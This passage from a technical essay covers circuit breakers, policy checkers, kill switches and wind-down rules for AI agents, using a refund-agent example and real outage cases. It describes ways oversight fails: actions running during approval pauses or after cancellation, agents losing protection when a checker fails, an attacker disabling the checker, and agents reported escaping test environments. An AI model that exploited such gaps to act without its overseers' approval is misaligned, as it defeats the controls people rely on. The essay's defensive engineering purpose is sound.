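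The current rule can be defended because the classifier still reviews later actions, and one set of mistaken blocks won't destroy hours of good work. But it removes the backstop Anthropic described in the earlier account against an agent that keeps pushing towards an outcome the user wouldn't want. An operator who runs the shop's agent overnight would need to add a separate stopping rule.

### How soon the denial limits trip

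Suppose the checker denies each action with probability q, independently of the others. To reach r denials in a row, the agent must first reach r − 1 in a row and then have one more review. With probability q that review completes the run, and otherwise the count starts again from zero. If E(r) is the expected number of reviews, then

E(r) = E(r − 1) + 1 + (1 − q) × E(r).

Starting from E(0) = 0, this works out to

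E(r) = (1 − q^r) / ((1 − q) × q^r).

A total of 20 denials takes 20/q reviews on average.

| Denial rate q | Reviews until 3 in a row | Reviews until 20 in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,010,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 8,420 | 400 |
| 20% | 155 | 100 |
| 50% | 14 | 40 |

At a rate of 1%, the total limit takes effect about 500 times sooner than the consecutive limit. The consecutive limit takes effect first only at rates above about 26%.

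It is realistic for about one per cent of reviewed actions to be denied. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use with a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review and seven were denied. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If denials were independent, a circuit breaker set to trip after three in a row would hardly ever do so at that rate.

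In practice, denials cluster, partly because the agent still has the same goal after a denial, so its next proposal is often a variation on the last. A checker that lacks some fact will also repeat its mistake, and Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier is missing context about the user's systems. Denying one step can also spoil later steps that depend on it, as in *LEANGUARD*'s medical cases.

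Three denials in a row come much sooner if one denial makes another more likely. Let q be the chance of a denial after an approved action, and p the chance of a denial right after another denial. The expected number of reviews until three denials in a row is then (1/q + 1 + p)/p². With q at 1% and p at 50%, a figure chosen only for illustration, that is about 406 reviews instead of a million, while reaching 20 denials in total takes roughly 1,000. A limit on consecutive denials therefore mainly detects an agent that is stuck or persistent, and it rarely trips on scattered false alarms.

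A running total has the opposite weakness, because it can trip simply when a session is very long. Within a session, the total resets only when it triggers a return to manual approval, so mistaken blocks add up. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on its employees' real use of Claude Code. At that rate, a well-behaved agent would collect 20 mistaken blocks in about 5,000 actions.

Codex's window of 50 avoids this because old denials drop out of it. If each review independently has a 1% chance of denial, the chance that a given set of 50 reviews contains ten or more denials is below one in ten billion. If each has a 20% chance, it is about 56%.

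### Spending and action rate

A breaker that counts denials won't trip if every action the agent takes is permitted. If the shop's policy allows refunds under $500, an agent could issue 40 refunds of $499 and pay out $19,960 without a single denial. The shop therefore also needs a breaker that tracks running totals of the agent's actions, such as the amount refunded, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall in prices even if no single trade broke a rule.

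The operator can set a limit on refunds per hour based on the normal rate. Suppose the shop averages ten refunds an hour and customers make their requests independently. A limit that trips at 20 in an hour would trip by chance about once in 290 hours, or every 12 days. A limit that trips at 30 would do so about once in four million hours. But refund requests also come in bursts. A faulty batch of lamps could bring 30 legitimate requests in an hour, so a tripped breaker should send the refunds to a person instead of rejecting them.

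The gateway should limit the total amount refunded as well as the number of refunds, since 19 refunds of $499 in an hour would stay under the rate limit. It should add each refund to the running total before it releases the payment. If it waits until the payment has gone through, several refunds in progress at once can each appear to fit within the limit.

The store that holds the records behind these totals can also fail. Anthropic describes spending caps for a company gateway that carries Claude Code's requests. The caps apply to the cost of using the model, not to what the agent buys. When spending reaches the cap, the gateway blocks requests and marks its reply so that Claude Code doesn't keep retrying. If the gateway can't read its spending records, it reports "spend limit unavailable" and blocks the request as a precaution. A refund breaker should likewise block refunds when it can't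 read an agent's total, because the agent may already have reached its limit.

### Who resets the breaker

Nygard's breaker resets itself, which suits a breaker on the checker because servers restart and networks recover on their own, and a probe can detect the recovery. An agent that has proposed three forbidden refunds will not necessarily behave better after 60 seconds, so a person should review the denials before resetting a breaker on the agent. Polly, a software library for handling faults, has a fourth state for such cases. Polly's *Circuit breaker* calls this state "isolated", and it blocks every operation until someone closes the breaker by hand.

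In Claude Code, a single approval is enough to reset the breaker and resume auto mode, and Anthropic reports that users approve nearly every prompt. A team could instead ask the person who resets the breaker to record a cause, such as a missing rule or a confused agent.

In LiteLLM and in the AIRS integration, the probe is the next real request. This is harmless for a cache lookup. But if the shop puts a breaker in front of its payment system, the probe would be a real refund, and a timeout would leave the shop unsure whether the customer had received the money. A read-only request, such as looking up an old transaction, is a safer probe.

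A good probe for the checker is a pair of test refunds with known answers, such as one for $700 that the policy must deny and one for $40 that it must allow. The gateway sends them only to the checker, never to the payment system. The breaker closes if both verdicts are right. Testing only whether the checker responds would miss a checker that has restarted with an empty policy and allows everything.

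A single successful probe doesn't show that the checker can handle full traffic. Hundreds of held refunds may be waiting, and releasing them all at once can overload a service that has just recovered, as happened in a Google Cloud outage in 2025. *Webhooks circuit breaker*, from the banking software maker Mambu, describes a half-open state that admits a limited number of trial requests and requires enough of them to succeed before the breaker closes. The shop could likewise release its backlog a few refunds at a time.

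### When only part of the checker fails

Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, argues that breakers suit modern large systems badly, because engineers design these systems to fail partially and breakers turn partial failures into complete ones. His example in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022) is a database split into three parts by the first letter of the key. If one part is overloaded, requests to it fail and the rest succeed. A breaker for the whole database must either trip, which cuts off users of the two healthy parts, or stay closed and do nothing.

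The shop could have this problem if it used one checker server for each of three regions and a single breaker for all of them. Suppose one server fails and a third of requests fail at random. Five failures in a row would take 363 requests on average by the run-length formula, or about six minutes at one request a second. The breaker would then open for all three regions. Each probe has a two-in-three chance of reaching a healthy server, so the breaker would stay open for about 90 seconds on average before it closed and the cycle repeated. It would be open about a fifth of the time. While it was open, a fail-closed gateway would hold every refund in the two healthy regions, and a gateway that received a synthetic "allow" would run every call unchecked.

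The usual solution is to use separate breakers. Saleor, which makes online-shop software, gives each connected app its own breaker (*Application Circuit Breakers*), so a failing shipping app does not block payments. Mambu keeps one for each destination, and Salesforce keeps one for each type of extension. The shop could have one for each tool or region, so that if a regional server failed, refunds would be held only in that region.

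Brooker objects that callers usually know too little about the inside of a service to use separate breakers well. The gateway must know how the service is divided to predict whether a particular call will work. This is less of a problem when the shop runs its own checker and knows which server handles which region than when the checker is an outside company's classifier, which may divide its traffic in ways the shop can't see.

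Separate breakers are also less reliable because each one handles fewer calls. In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022), Brooker simulated 100 clients, each with its own breaker, and found that the breakers began to trip at around half the intended failure rate. When he divided the same traffic among 1,000 clients, the breakers tripped too early. The cause is sampling error. If a checker fails 30% of the time, a breaker set to trip above 50% will trip by mistake about 5% of the time if it counts ten calls, but almost never if it counts 100. A team that splits its breakers by both tool and region may have some that handle only a few calls an hour. Sharing counts between breakers would avoid this, but Brooker notes that it makes the system much more complex.

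Some of Brooker's readers suggested another remedy, a breaker that stops only retries and lets every first attempt through. He tested it in the same simulation. In the shop's partial outage, the two healthy regions would keep receiving verdicts, and the gateway would try to check each call in the failing region once before holding it. This suits a checker that fails quickly. If the checker hangs, each first attempt still ties up the gateway until the time limit, which is the problem that LiteLLM's breaker solves.

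## What state a stopped agent should be left in

When a gateway fails closed or a breaker trips, the agent's next tool call does not run. Calls that the gateway allowed a few seconds earlier may still be taking effect, so an operator has to decide what to do with unfinished work.

### What keeps going after a stop

Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent. If the shop's operator stops the agent two seconds after it sent a payment instruction to the bank, the shop has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop.

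Stopping an agent during a database migration can leave the data half converted. Suppose the agent is converting 100,000 customer records to a new format. If it does this in a single transaction, the database undoes the whole job when the connection closes. But large migrations often save their work in batches. If the agent is stopped after saving 60,000 converted records, the other 40,000 are still in the old format, and there may be no version of the software that can read all 100,000.

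The agent may also have handed part of its work to a sub-agent that runs as a separate process with its own login. Ending the main agent's process doesn't end the sub-agent's unless a developer has linked the two.

An operator needs a wind-down program that blocks new actions, lists the unfinished ones and applies a rule to each. It should be ordinary code with its own access to the logs and the payment system, because the agent's model may be the part that has failed.

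### Choosing a safe state

The state a stopped agent should be left in depends on what it was doing and why it stopped. Vehicles and industrial plants need different rules because stopping them can itself be dangerous.

| Rule for unfinished work | Suitable when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold and queue | Waiting does little harm, and nothing else depends on the unfinished work | The request is out of date when it finally runs |
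| Finish the current step | The step is short, the checker has allowed it, and it is worse half done than done | The step was itself the mistake |
| Undo earlier steps with compensating transactions | A reverse action exists, and nobody has relied on the result | The reversal fails or causes new harm |
| Continue read-only | Reading is harmless, and the operator still trusts the agent | A misbehaving agent keeps its access to private data |
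| Hand over to a person | Someone with the authority and the facts can act in time | Nobody is available, or the person knows too little |

A compensating transaction is a new action that reverses the effect of an earlier one. *Sagas* (1987), by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, describes the method for long-running database jobs. It splits a job into steps T1, T2, …, Tn, each of which takes effect separately, and pairs the steps with compensating transactions C1, C2 and so on. If the job stops after step j, the system runs Cj, then works back to C1. The job ends either with every step complete or with every completed step reversed.

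Reversing a step may not undo all its effects, because other people and programs may have acted on the result in the meantime. Some actions can be only partly reversed. A shop can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the customer will still have read the original.

Operators should write the rules for a stopped agent's state in advance, especially if the stop is automatic. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". With such a procedure, nobody is there to choose a safe state when the agent stops.

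### A refund agent stopped halfway

A customer asks the shop to send the $40 refund on order 1182 to a new bank account. The agent plans to replace the bank details on file (T1) and then pay the refund (T2). The checker allows T1 and it runs, but the agent stops before T2. The shop now has the new bank details on file and still owes the customer $40.

Holding the refund helps, but it leaves the new details in use. If the shop pays other refunds in a nightly batch, the batch program will send them to the new account. If the request is fraudulent, the thief will receive those refunds even though the gateway held T2. The shop can prevent this by marking the new details "unconfirmed" and having the payment system refuse to pay any unconfirmed account.

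If the agent is stopped during T1, the new details may be in the shop's records but not yet at its payment provider. The wind-down program could finish T1 so that both records match. It should not start T2, because the checker has not approved or rejected the payment, and recovering money is harder than correcting a record.

Undoing T1 means restoring the old bank details. This is sensible if the customer still controls the old account, but harmful if the customer asked for the change because a thief had taken over that account. The reversal, C1, also changes bank details, so a fail-closed gateway will hold it while the checker is down. To avoid this, the shop can have the checker decide on C1 at the same time as T1. C1 should run only if the record still contains the details that T1 wrote. Otherwise it could overwrite a correction the customer has made since.

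If T2 had already gone out, the wind-down program would look up the payment by its idempotency key. It could cancel a pending payment if the provider allows it. If the payment had completed and gone to the wrong account, C2 would only be a request to return the money, and the recipient may refuse. Steps that are hard to reverse should therefore come last.

Read-only access is reasonable during a checker outage because it lets the agent keep looking up orders while the refund waits. If the agent stopped because it kept proposing forbidden actions, it should also lose access to customers' bank details.

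The person who takes over needs to know the old and new details, the amount and key of the unpaid refund, why the agent stopped and when a decision is due. They should confirm the request by calling the phone number that was on file before the agent changed anything.

If the checker is down, the best combination is probably to mark the new details as unconfirmed, queue the refund and leave the agent with read-only access. Once the checker recovers, the gateway requests new verdicts on both steps and pays the refund using the original key. If the agent was stopped because of its conduct, a person should review both steps. The shop could also avoid the halfway state by attaching the new account to this refund only. The agent would then make a single tool call and never change the customer's record.

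### Stop controls that let actions through

All of this depends on the agent stopping when told to. Khan (2026) tested this in *Stop Means Stop* on six open-source frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. The frameworks offer controls such as a pause for human approval, cancellation and timeouts. Khan ran small fixed programs through them, without a language model, and recorded when each action took effect.

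| Framework | Another action ran during an approval pause | An earlier action ran twice after approval | An action ran after cancellation | An action ran after its deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | No result | Yes | Yes |
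| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The problem in the first column is the most serious. Suppose the shop's agent proposes a refund and a change of bank details at the same moment, and the refund needs approval. The framework pauses the refund but still changes the bank details. If the reviewer then rejects the whole request because it looks fraudulent, the new details are already on file. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval ran during the pause, while none of the 694 that came later or depended on the approval did.

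Whether cancelling a run stops a tool depends on how the tool runs. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread could finish its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. A payment may therefore have gone out even if the run was reported as cancelled. OpenAI's framework avoids a similar problem with timeouts by not allowing time limits on tools it can't interrupt.

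Khan then connected four live models to LangGraph. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the approval pause:

| Model | Runs in which an action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

The action ran whenever a model proposed the risky combination. The overall rate therefore reflects how often models propose such combinations, and Khan chose three tasks that tend to produce them.

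On τ-bench, a separate customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude mostly made one change at a time. GPT-4o combined changes in 9 of the 52 batches that contained an action needing approval, and Claude never did. But on five jobs that each involved two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o proposed both at once in all 500 runs. Newer models may behave differently, and these figures don't measure how often models combine changes in ordinary use. Khan also found 13 public reports of related faults, but none describes an action that ran while a person was deciding.

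Switching to more reliable software solves only part of the problem. Khan tested Temporal, an engine designed to resume long jobs after a crash. It did not repeat completed actions, but it ran a second action while the first was waiting for approval. Temporal's documentation includes no guarantee against this.

### What the repair guarantees

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small program outside the framework that must release each action before it takes effect. It holds an action that needs approval until someone approves or rejects it, while other branches of the agent's work can continue. It permanently blocks rejected actions, repeated keys, and anything from a cancelled run, even if a leftover thread submits it late. With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs let an action through during a pause.

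An approval request could wait forever if nobody answers. Khan therefore tested an add-on that rejects a held action after a deadline, after which a later approval has no effect. A shop that used this would need a deadline longer than the nights and weekends when its staff are away, or valid refunds would expire before anyone saw them. SoundGate also loses undecided holds when it restarts, so the shop would have to store its refund queue elsewhere.

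Khan proved that a mathematical model of SoundGate's decision logic follows the safety rules for any number of runs and actions. The program that runs has been tested extensively but has no such proof. It matched the model on 12 million random operations, and on every operation from every reachable state in a small version with two runs and two keys. Another tool checked every possible ordering in small cases with two threads. This work exposed two bugs that earlier tests had missed, one of which could release the same action twice.

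The guarantee holds only if every action goes through SoundGate. Khan enforced this for network traffic with operating-system rules that let a tool connect only to SoundGate, and used further restrictions for files and local connections. SoundGate doesn't reverse actions, so if it has released a payment and the bank is processing it, the shop still needs a rule for the unfinished work.

### Permissions that expire

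A stop message can fail to arrive. If the shop gives a sub-agent its own login to the customer database and then loses contact with the sub-agent, it can keep working as long as the login is valid. The shop can avoid this by making the permission expire unless the gateway renews it. Computer scientists call this kind of permission a lease, a term that Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced for shared files in 1989.

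Suppose each lease lasts five minutes and the gateway renews it every minute. If the gateway fails, the sub-agent has between four and five minutes of authority left, and then the database refuses its requests. At one call per second, it could make up to 300 more calls. Outages of less than four minutes would not interrupt it. With a 30-second lease renewed every ten seconds, the sub-agent could make at most 30 more calls, but a 30-second outage would stop it.

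The database should check the lease against its own clock, since the sub-agent's clock may be wrong. It should also check the lease when it runs a request, because a request queued at 12:04 may not run until 12:10, by which time the lease may have expired. The gateway must refuse to renew the lease of an agent that an operator or breaker has stopped. Otherwise, a separate program that renews every lease automatically would keep the stopped agent's lease active.

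An expiring lease can leave work half done. For example, a migration batch that takes eight minutes will outlast a five-minute lease if the gateway fails. The agent can use smaller batches or obtain a longer lease before it starts.

Cloud providers already offer time-limited credentials. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". A credential that lasts a day would satisfy that advice but be of little use in an emergency. Time limits add little for calls that already need a fresh permit from the gateway. They are most useful for sub-agents, background jobs and direct logins that the gateway does not check each time.

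### Stops ordered from outside

Several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped their test environments led governments to issue advice and lawmakers to propose rules on shutting AI systems down. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August, which formal guidance will later replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports the NCSC's advice that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" quickly if an agent behaves unexpectedly.

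Ending the agent's own process may not be enough. According to Gulf News, the NCSC says an emergency stop may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers that run their models. This would halt a sub-agent that kept running after its parent stopped. Losing network access could also prevent the shop from checking a pending payment, so the wind-down program should run on a machine that keeps its network access.

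The advice also covers an agent's instructions, which should state when it must stop and ask a person. DIGIT quotes the NCSC's warning not to "rely on prompting alone", since an agent on a long task may lose important instructions when software compresses its context. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that in earlier guidance, from May, the NCSC told organisations to decide who can stop an agent before they deploy it.

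Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act doesn't define that state, so providers have to work it out for each system. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It names backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, but doesn't require them.

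The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. An ordinary refund agent would probably be in neither group.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland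 Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident, which would not include incidents during structured testing. Defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day.

On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, a member will have to introduce it again.

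The AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and leave its use to the developer. Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A House member introduced a bill of the same name on 24 September. In November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) described bipartisan interest in kill switches but called the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

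A shutdown order can also cut off people who have done nothing wrong. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. CEPA, a policy institute, argues that the order, which was meant to prevent attacks on computer systems, hurt people who defend against them.

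Mythos 5 later returned for about 100 vetted US institutions. The Center for Data Innovation says this proves that narrower measures were available from the start. It wants regulators to restrict the dangerous function or limit access by tier before they order a global shutdown, unless there is a credible risk of catastrophic harm. This works only if the developer can separate functions and users, and in June Anthropic could not separate users by nationality.

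A business that uses someone else's model can't control when such an order comes. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that suddenly losing a model could disrupt workflows. The shop could keep a second model ready, but it should have the same permissions and go through the same gateway as the first. Before the replacement takes over any refund, the wind-down program should settle the first agent's unfinished payments so the replacement doesn't pay them again.

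## How to weigh availability against safety

Holding refunds during an outage protects the shop from bad payments but makes honest customers wait for their money. Before an outage, an operator can compare the harm from bad actions with the harm from delay for each tool and set the gateway to fail open or closed accordingly.

### A break-even rule

Suppose the checker is down and the agent proposes an action. Let p be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, d the share of those that the checker would catch, and L the loss from one harmful action. Letting the action through adds an expected loss of p × d × L. The d is there because a working checker would have missed some harmful actions anyway. Holding the action until the checker recovers costs c, which includes the customer's wait and any extra calls to the support desk. The gateway should fail closed when

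pdL > c.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day and its checker is up 99.9% of the time. About 365 of the year's 365,000 actions get no verdict. If p = 0.1%, d = 90% and L = $50,000, then pdL = 0.001 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $45. The operator should hold these actions if each hold costs less than $45 and let them through if it costs more.

Failing open would cost this operator an expected $16,400 a year. The chance of at least one such loss in a given year is only about 28%, so a year without one is weak evidence of whether the choice was right.

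Wrong verdicts cost far more in this example. The agent proposes about 365 harmful actions a year, and even a checker that never went down would miss a tenth of them, costing about $1.8 million. Raising d from 90% to 91% would save $182,500, eleven times the cost of failing open. With figures like these, the operator should improve the checker's accuracy before its uptime.

The answer also differs between tools. The table applies the rule to the shop, again with invented inputs. Throughout, p is 1% and d is 90%.

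| Action | L | pdL | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about opening hours | $1 | $0.01 | $0.50 | Let through |
| $40 refund | $40 | $0.36 | $0.30 | Hold, narrowly |
| $499 refund | $499 | $4.49 | $0.30 | Hold |
| Change of bank details | $5,000 | $45 | $2 | Hold |

The result for the $40 refund would reverse if a hold cost seven cents more. The hardest input to estimate is usually p, because harmful actions are rare. If the shop has reviewed 3,000 actions and found none harmful, p could still be 0.1%, since at that rate about 5% of samples that size would contain no harmful actions. If p in the first example could be ten times higher or lower, the break-even cost could be anywhere from $4.50 to $450.

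If the operator sets no rule, the agent's model may choose between availability and safety itself. In experiments in *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), agents called a protection service themselves, and the first three calls failed. Without an added defence, the agents lost the protection in 75.0% of cases with Qwen Plus, 57.1% with GPT-4o mini and 47.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Queues and irreversible losses

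If held actions can wait in a queue, c is only the cost of the delay, which depends on how long each outage lasts. A checker that is up 99.9% of the time is down for 8.8 hours a year. If a delay costs $10 per action per hour and the downtime comes as one long outage, the average held action waits 4.4 hours and c is about $44, almost the break-even figure. Splitting the same downtime into 526 one-minute outages cuts the average wait to 30 seconds and c to about eight cents.

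During an outage, the operator needs to estimate how much longer the checker will be down. The hours an action has already waited shouldn't affect the decision, because releasing it can't recover them. If delay costs $10 an hour, releasing the queue unchecked makes sense only if the remaining wait is likely to exceed four and a half hours.

Some actions lose all their value if delayed, such as a bid in an auction that closes in a minute. Holding the bid amounts to cancelling it, so c is the bid's whole value. But cancelling also prevents the harmful bids that the checker would have missed, so the operator should compare c with pL instead of pdL.

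L is the loss that remains after any recovery. If the operator in the first example could recover 80% of a bad payment, L would fall from $50,000 to $10,000 and the break-even cost would fall to $9. A held payment can still go out later, which is another reason to fail closed when the loss is irreversible and c is uncertain.

An average can also hide a loss that the operator couldn't survive. With d at 90%, a one-in-100,000 chance that an action loses $5 million gives the same $45 as before. A shop with $1 million in the bank should hold that action even if the hold costs $100. It should be just as cautious about irreversible harm to customers, which belongs in L even if the shop never pays for it.

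### When an attacker can cause the outage

So far we have assumed that p is the same during an outage as at any other time. That assumption is wrong if an attacker can disable the checker, because harmful actions will then arrive while the checker is down.

Web browsers had to choose between availability and safety when checking for revoked certificates. A certificate vouches for a website's identity, and the authority that issued it can revoke it if, for example, someone steals the site's key. Browsers asked the authority whether a certificate was still valid, but loaded the site anyway if no answer came. Requiring an answer would have locked people out on public Wi-Fi, where login pages often block such requests. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because an attacker who can intercept the connection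 can often block the check too.

Even uncommon attacks can greatly raise the break-even cost. Suppose nine in ten unchecked actions in the first example come during accidental outages, when p is 0.1%, and the rest during attacks, when p is 20%. The average p is then 2.09%, and the break-even cost rises from $45 to about $940. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to cause outages.

An attacker can also exploit a fail-closed gateway by disabling the checker, which stops the shop from paying anyone. This attack delays payments but doesn't steal them, and for refunds a delay is usually a smaller loss than theft.

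Chrome's developers planned to drop the network check and send browsers a list of important revocations through the software updater. To defeat the list, an attacker would have to block every update from the moment of revocation, rather than one request during the attack.

### Dangerous and spurious failures

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for industrial plants classify failures by their effect. Their main standard, IEC 61508, covers safety systems that rely on electronics and software. It defines a "safe failure" as one that triggers the safety function when it isn't needed, or makes this more likely (quoted in Ye, 2020, *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*). Engineers call the unneeded shutdown a spurious trip. A dangerous failure impedes or disables the safety action (Lundteigen, 2026, *Reliability and Safety Analysis*).

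The same fault can be safe in one system and dangerous in another. A valve that fails to close is dangerous if closing is the safety action, but not if opening is. A checker crash is likewise safe if the gateway fails closed and dangerous if it fails open. Engineers can sometimes turn a dangerous fault into a safe one. In Lundteigen's hardware example, they rewire a relay so that it needs power during normal operation, and a power cut then leads to the safe state instead of disabling the protection.

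Lundteigen also separates failures that are immediately evident from hidden ones. A hidden dangerous failure is the worst kind, because the protection stays off until someone tests it. The errors that Gemini CLI's policy enforcer hides are of this kind.

Ye warns that frequent spurious trips, despite being called "safe", reduce operators' trust, and operators may then bypass the safety function, sometimes permanently. Each restart also gives people another chance to make a mistake. If a shop's checker often holds good refunds, staff might switch it off, so c should include that risk.

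IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips for each safety function. The operator in the first example could set a similar limit of, say, 100 held actions a year. The checker would then have to be up about 99.97% of the time.

### Two checkers

A second checker makes outages rarer. If each is down 0.1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down one time in a million, or about 32 seconds a year. But a common-cause failure can disable both at once. The usual model, which Ye also uses, assigns a share β of each component's failures to causes that affect all of them. If each checker is down for a share q of the time, both are down for about

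βq + ((1 − β)q)².

With β at 10%, this comes to about one in 10,000, or 53 minutes a year. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so a third checker exposed to the same causes would barely help. Reducing β to 1% would cut the figure to about six minutes.

To reduce β, an operator has to find what the checkers have in common. Lundteigen's list includes identical components, a shared location, the same maintenance staff and similar software. Two checkers that use the same company's model and read the same policy file share at least two of these.

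The operator must also decide whether the gateway accepts a verdict from either checker, using the second only when the first doesn't respond, or requires both to allow the action. Ye describes a similar choice for a pipeline with two shutdown valves in a row. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, so protection is lost only if both fail, but either can also close unnecessarily, which doubles the rate of spurious shutdowns.

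The next table compares the options for 1,000 actions a day. It assumes that each checker misses 10% of harmful actions and wrongly denies 0.5% of harmless ones, and that a tenth of all outages and errors have a shared cause.

| Rule | Actions a year without the verdicts needed | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 365 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Either may answer | 37 | 10% | 0.5% |
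| Both must allow | 693 | 1.8% | 0.95% |
| Two of three must allow | 37 | 3.3% | 0.06% |

With L at $50,000, requiring both checkers to allow an action prevents about 30 more losses a year than using a single checker, saving roughly $1.5 million. It also holds or wrongly denies about 2,000 more actions, which would cost under $90,000 even at $45 each. For answers about opening hours, where a miss costs almost nothing, the shop would do better to let an answer through if either checker allows it. The three-checker rule does well on every measure but needs three verdicts for each action. All the gains in accuracy depend on the checkers making different mistakes, and models trained on similar data may have more than a tenth of their mistakes in common.

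A gateway could also require verdicts from both checkers when both are up and accept a single verdict when one is down. An attacker could then disable the stricter checker and face only the weaker one, so this rule suits actions whose potential losses are small.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's policy checker, Service Control, handles every request that a program sends to Google's cloud services. It checks whether the sender is authorised and within its quota, the limit on how much it may use. Google runs a copy in every region of its cloud, and on 12 June 2025 all the copies failed together. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), explains how.

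On 29 May, Google added a new quota check. Its code couldn't handle missing data, and Google hadn't put it behind a switch for turning it on gradually. Engineers released it region by region without trouble, because no policy used the new check yet. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it worldwide within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields and crashed, then restarted and crashed again. The regional copies didn't protect against this fault because they all ran the same code on the same data.

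Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40. Smaller regions then began to recover. In some larger regions, restarting copies of the program all read from the same database table at once and overloaded it. Google had not programmed them to spread out the load by waiting a random, increasing time between attempts. Engineers limited how many copies could start and redirected some traffic to other databases, and the slowest region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

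The outage also disabled Google's status page, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and received no alarm.

The fault spread to other companies. Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for many websites, reports that it lost a large set of services that day for 2 hours and 28 minutes. These services depended on a storage system that partly used an outside cloud provider, which ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, identifies as Google Cloud. They included Workers AI, which runs AI models. A shop with one checker on Google Cloud and a backup on Workers AI could have lost both, even though it paid two suppliers. *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (Robinson and Trautmann) describes Cloudflare's later changes to the storage system.

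Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that Service Control can still serve requests when one check fails. Google also promised to copy policy data in stages, with time to detect errors.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Five months later, a faulty data file at Cloudflare interrupted much of the traffic the company carries. Cloudflare's Bot Management uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to have come from a person or a program. The model needs a list of the request traits it examines, called features, and Cloudflare refreshes this list every five minutes.

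On 18 November, according to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions caused the query that builds the list to return duplicate rows. The list normally had about 60 features. The duplicates pushed it past 200, the most the software could load, and the software crashed.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one, and the bad file affected the two differently. The new version failed closed by accident, returning error pages for any traffic that depended on the bot module. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. A rule for missing verdicts would not have caught this second failure, because the old version still returned verdicts, even though they were wrong.

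At first only some of the database servers had the change, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew because Cloudflare's status page happened to go down at the same time. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, and everything was back to normal by 17:06.

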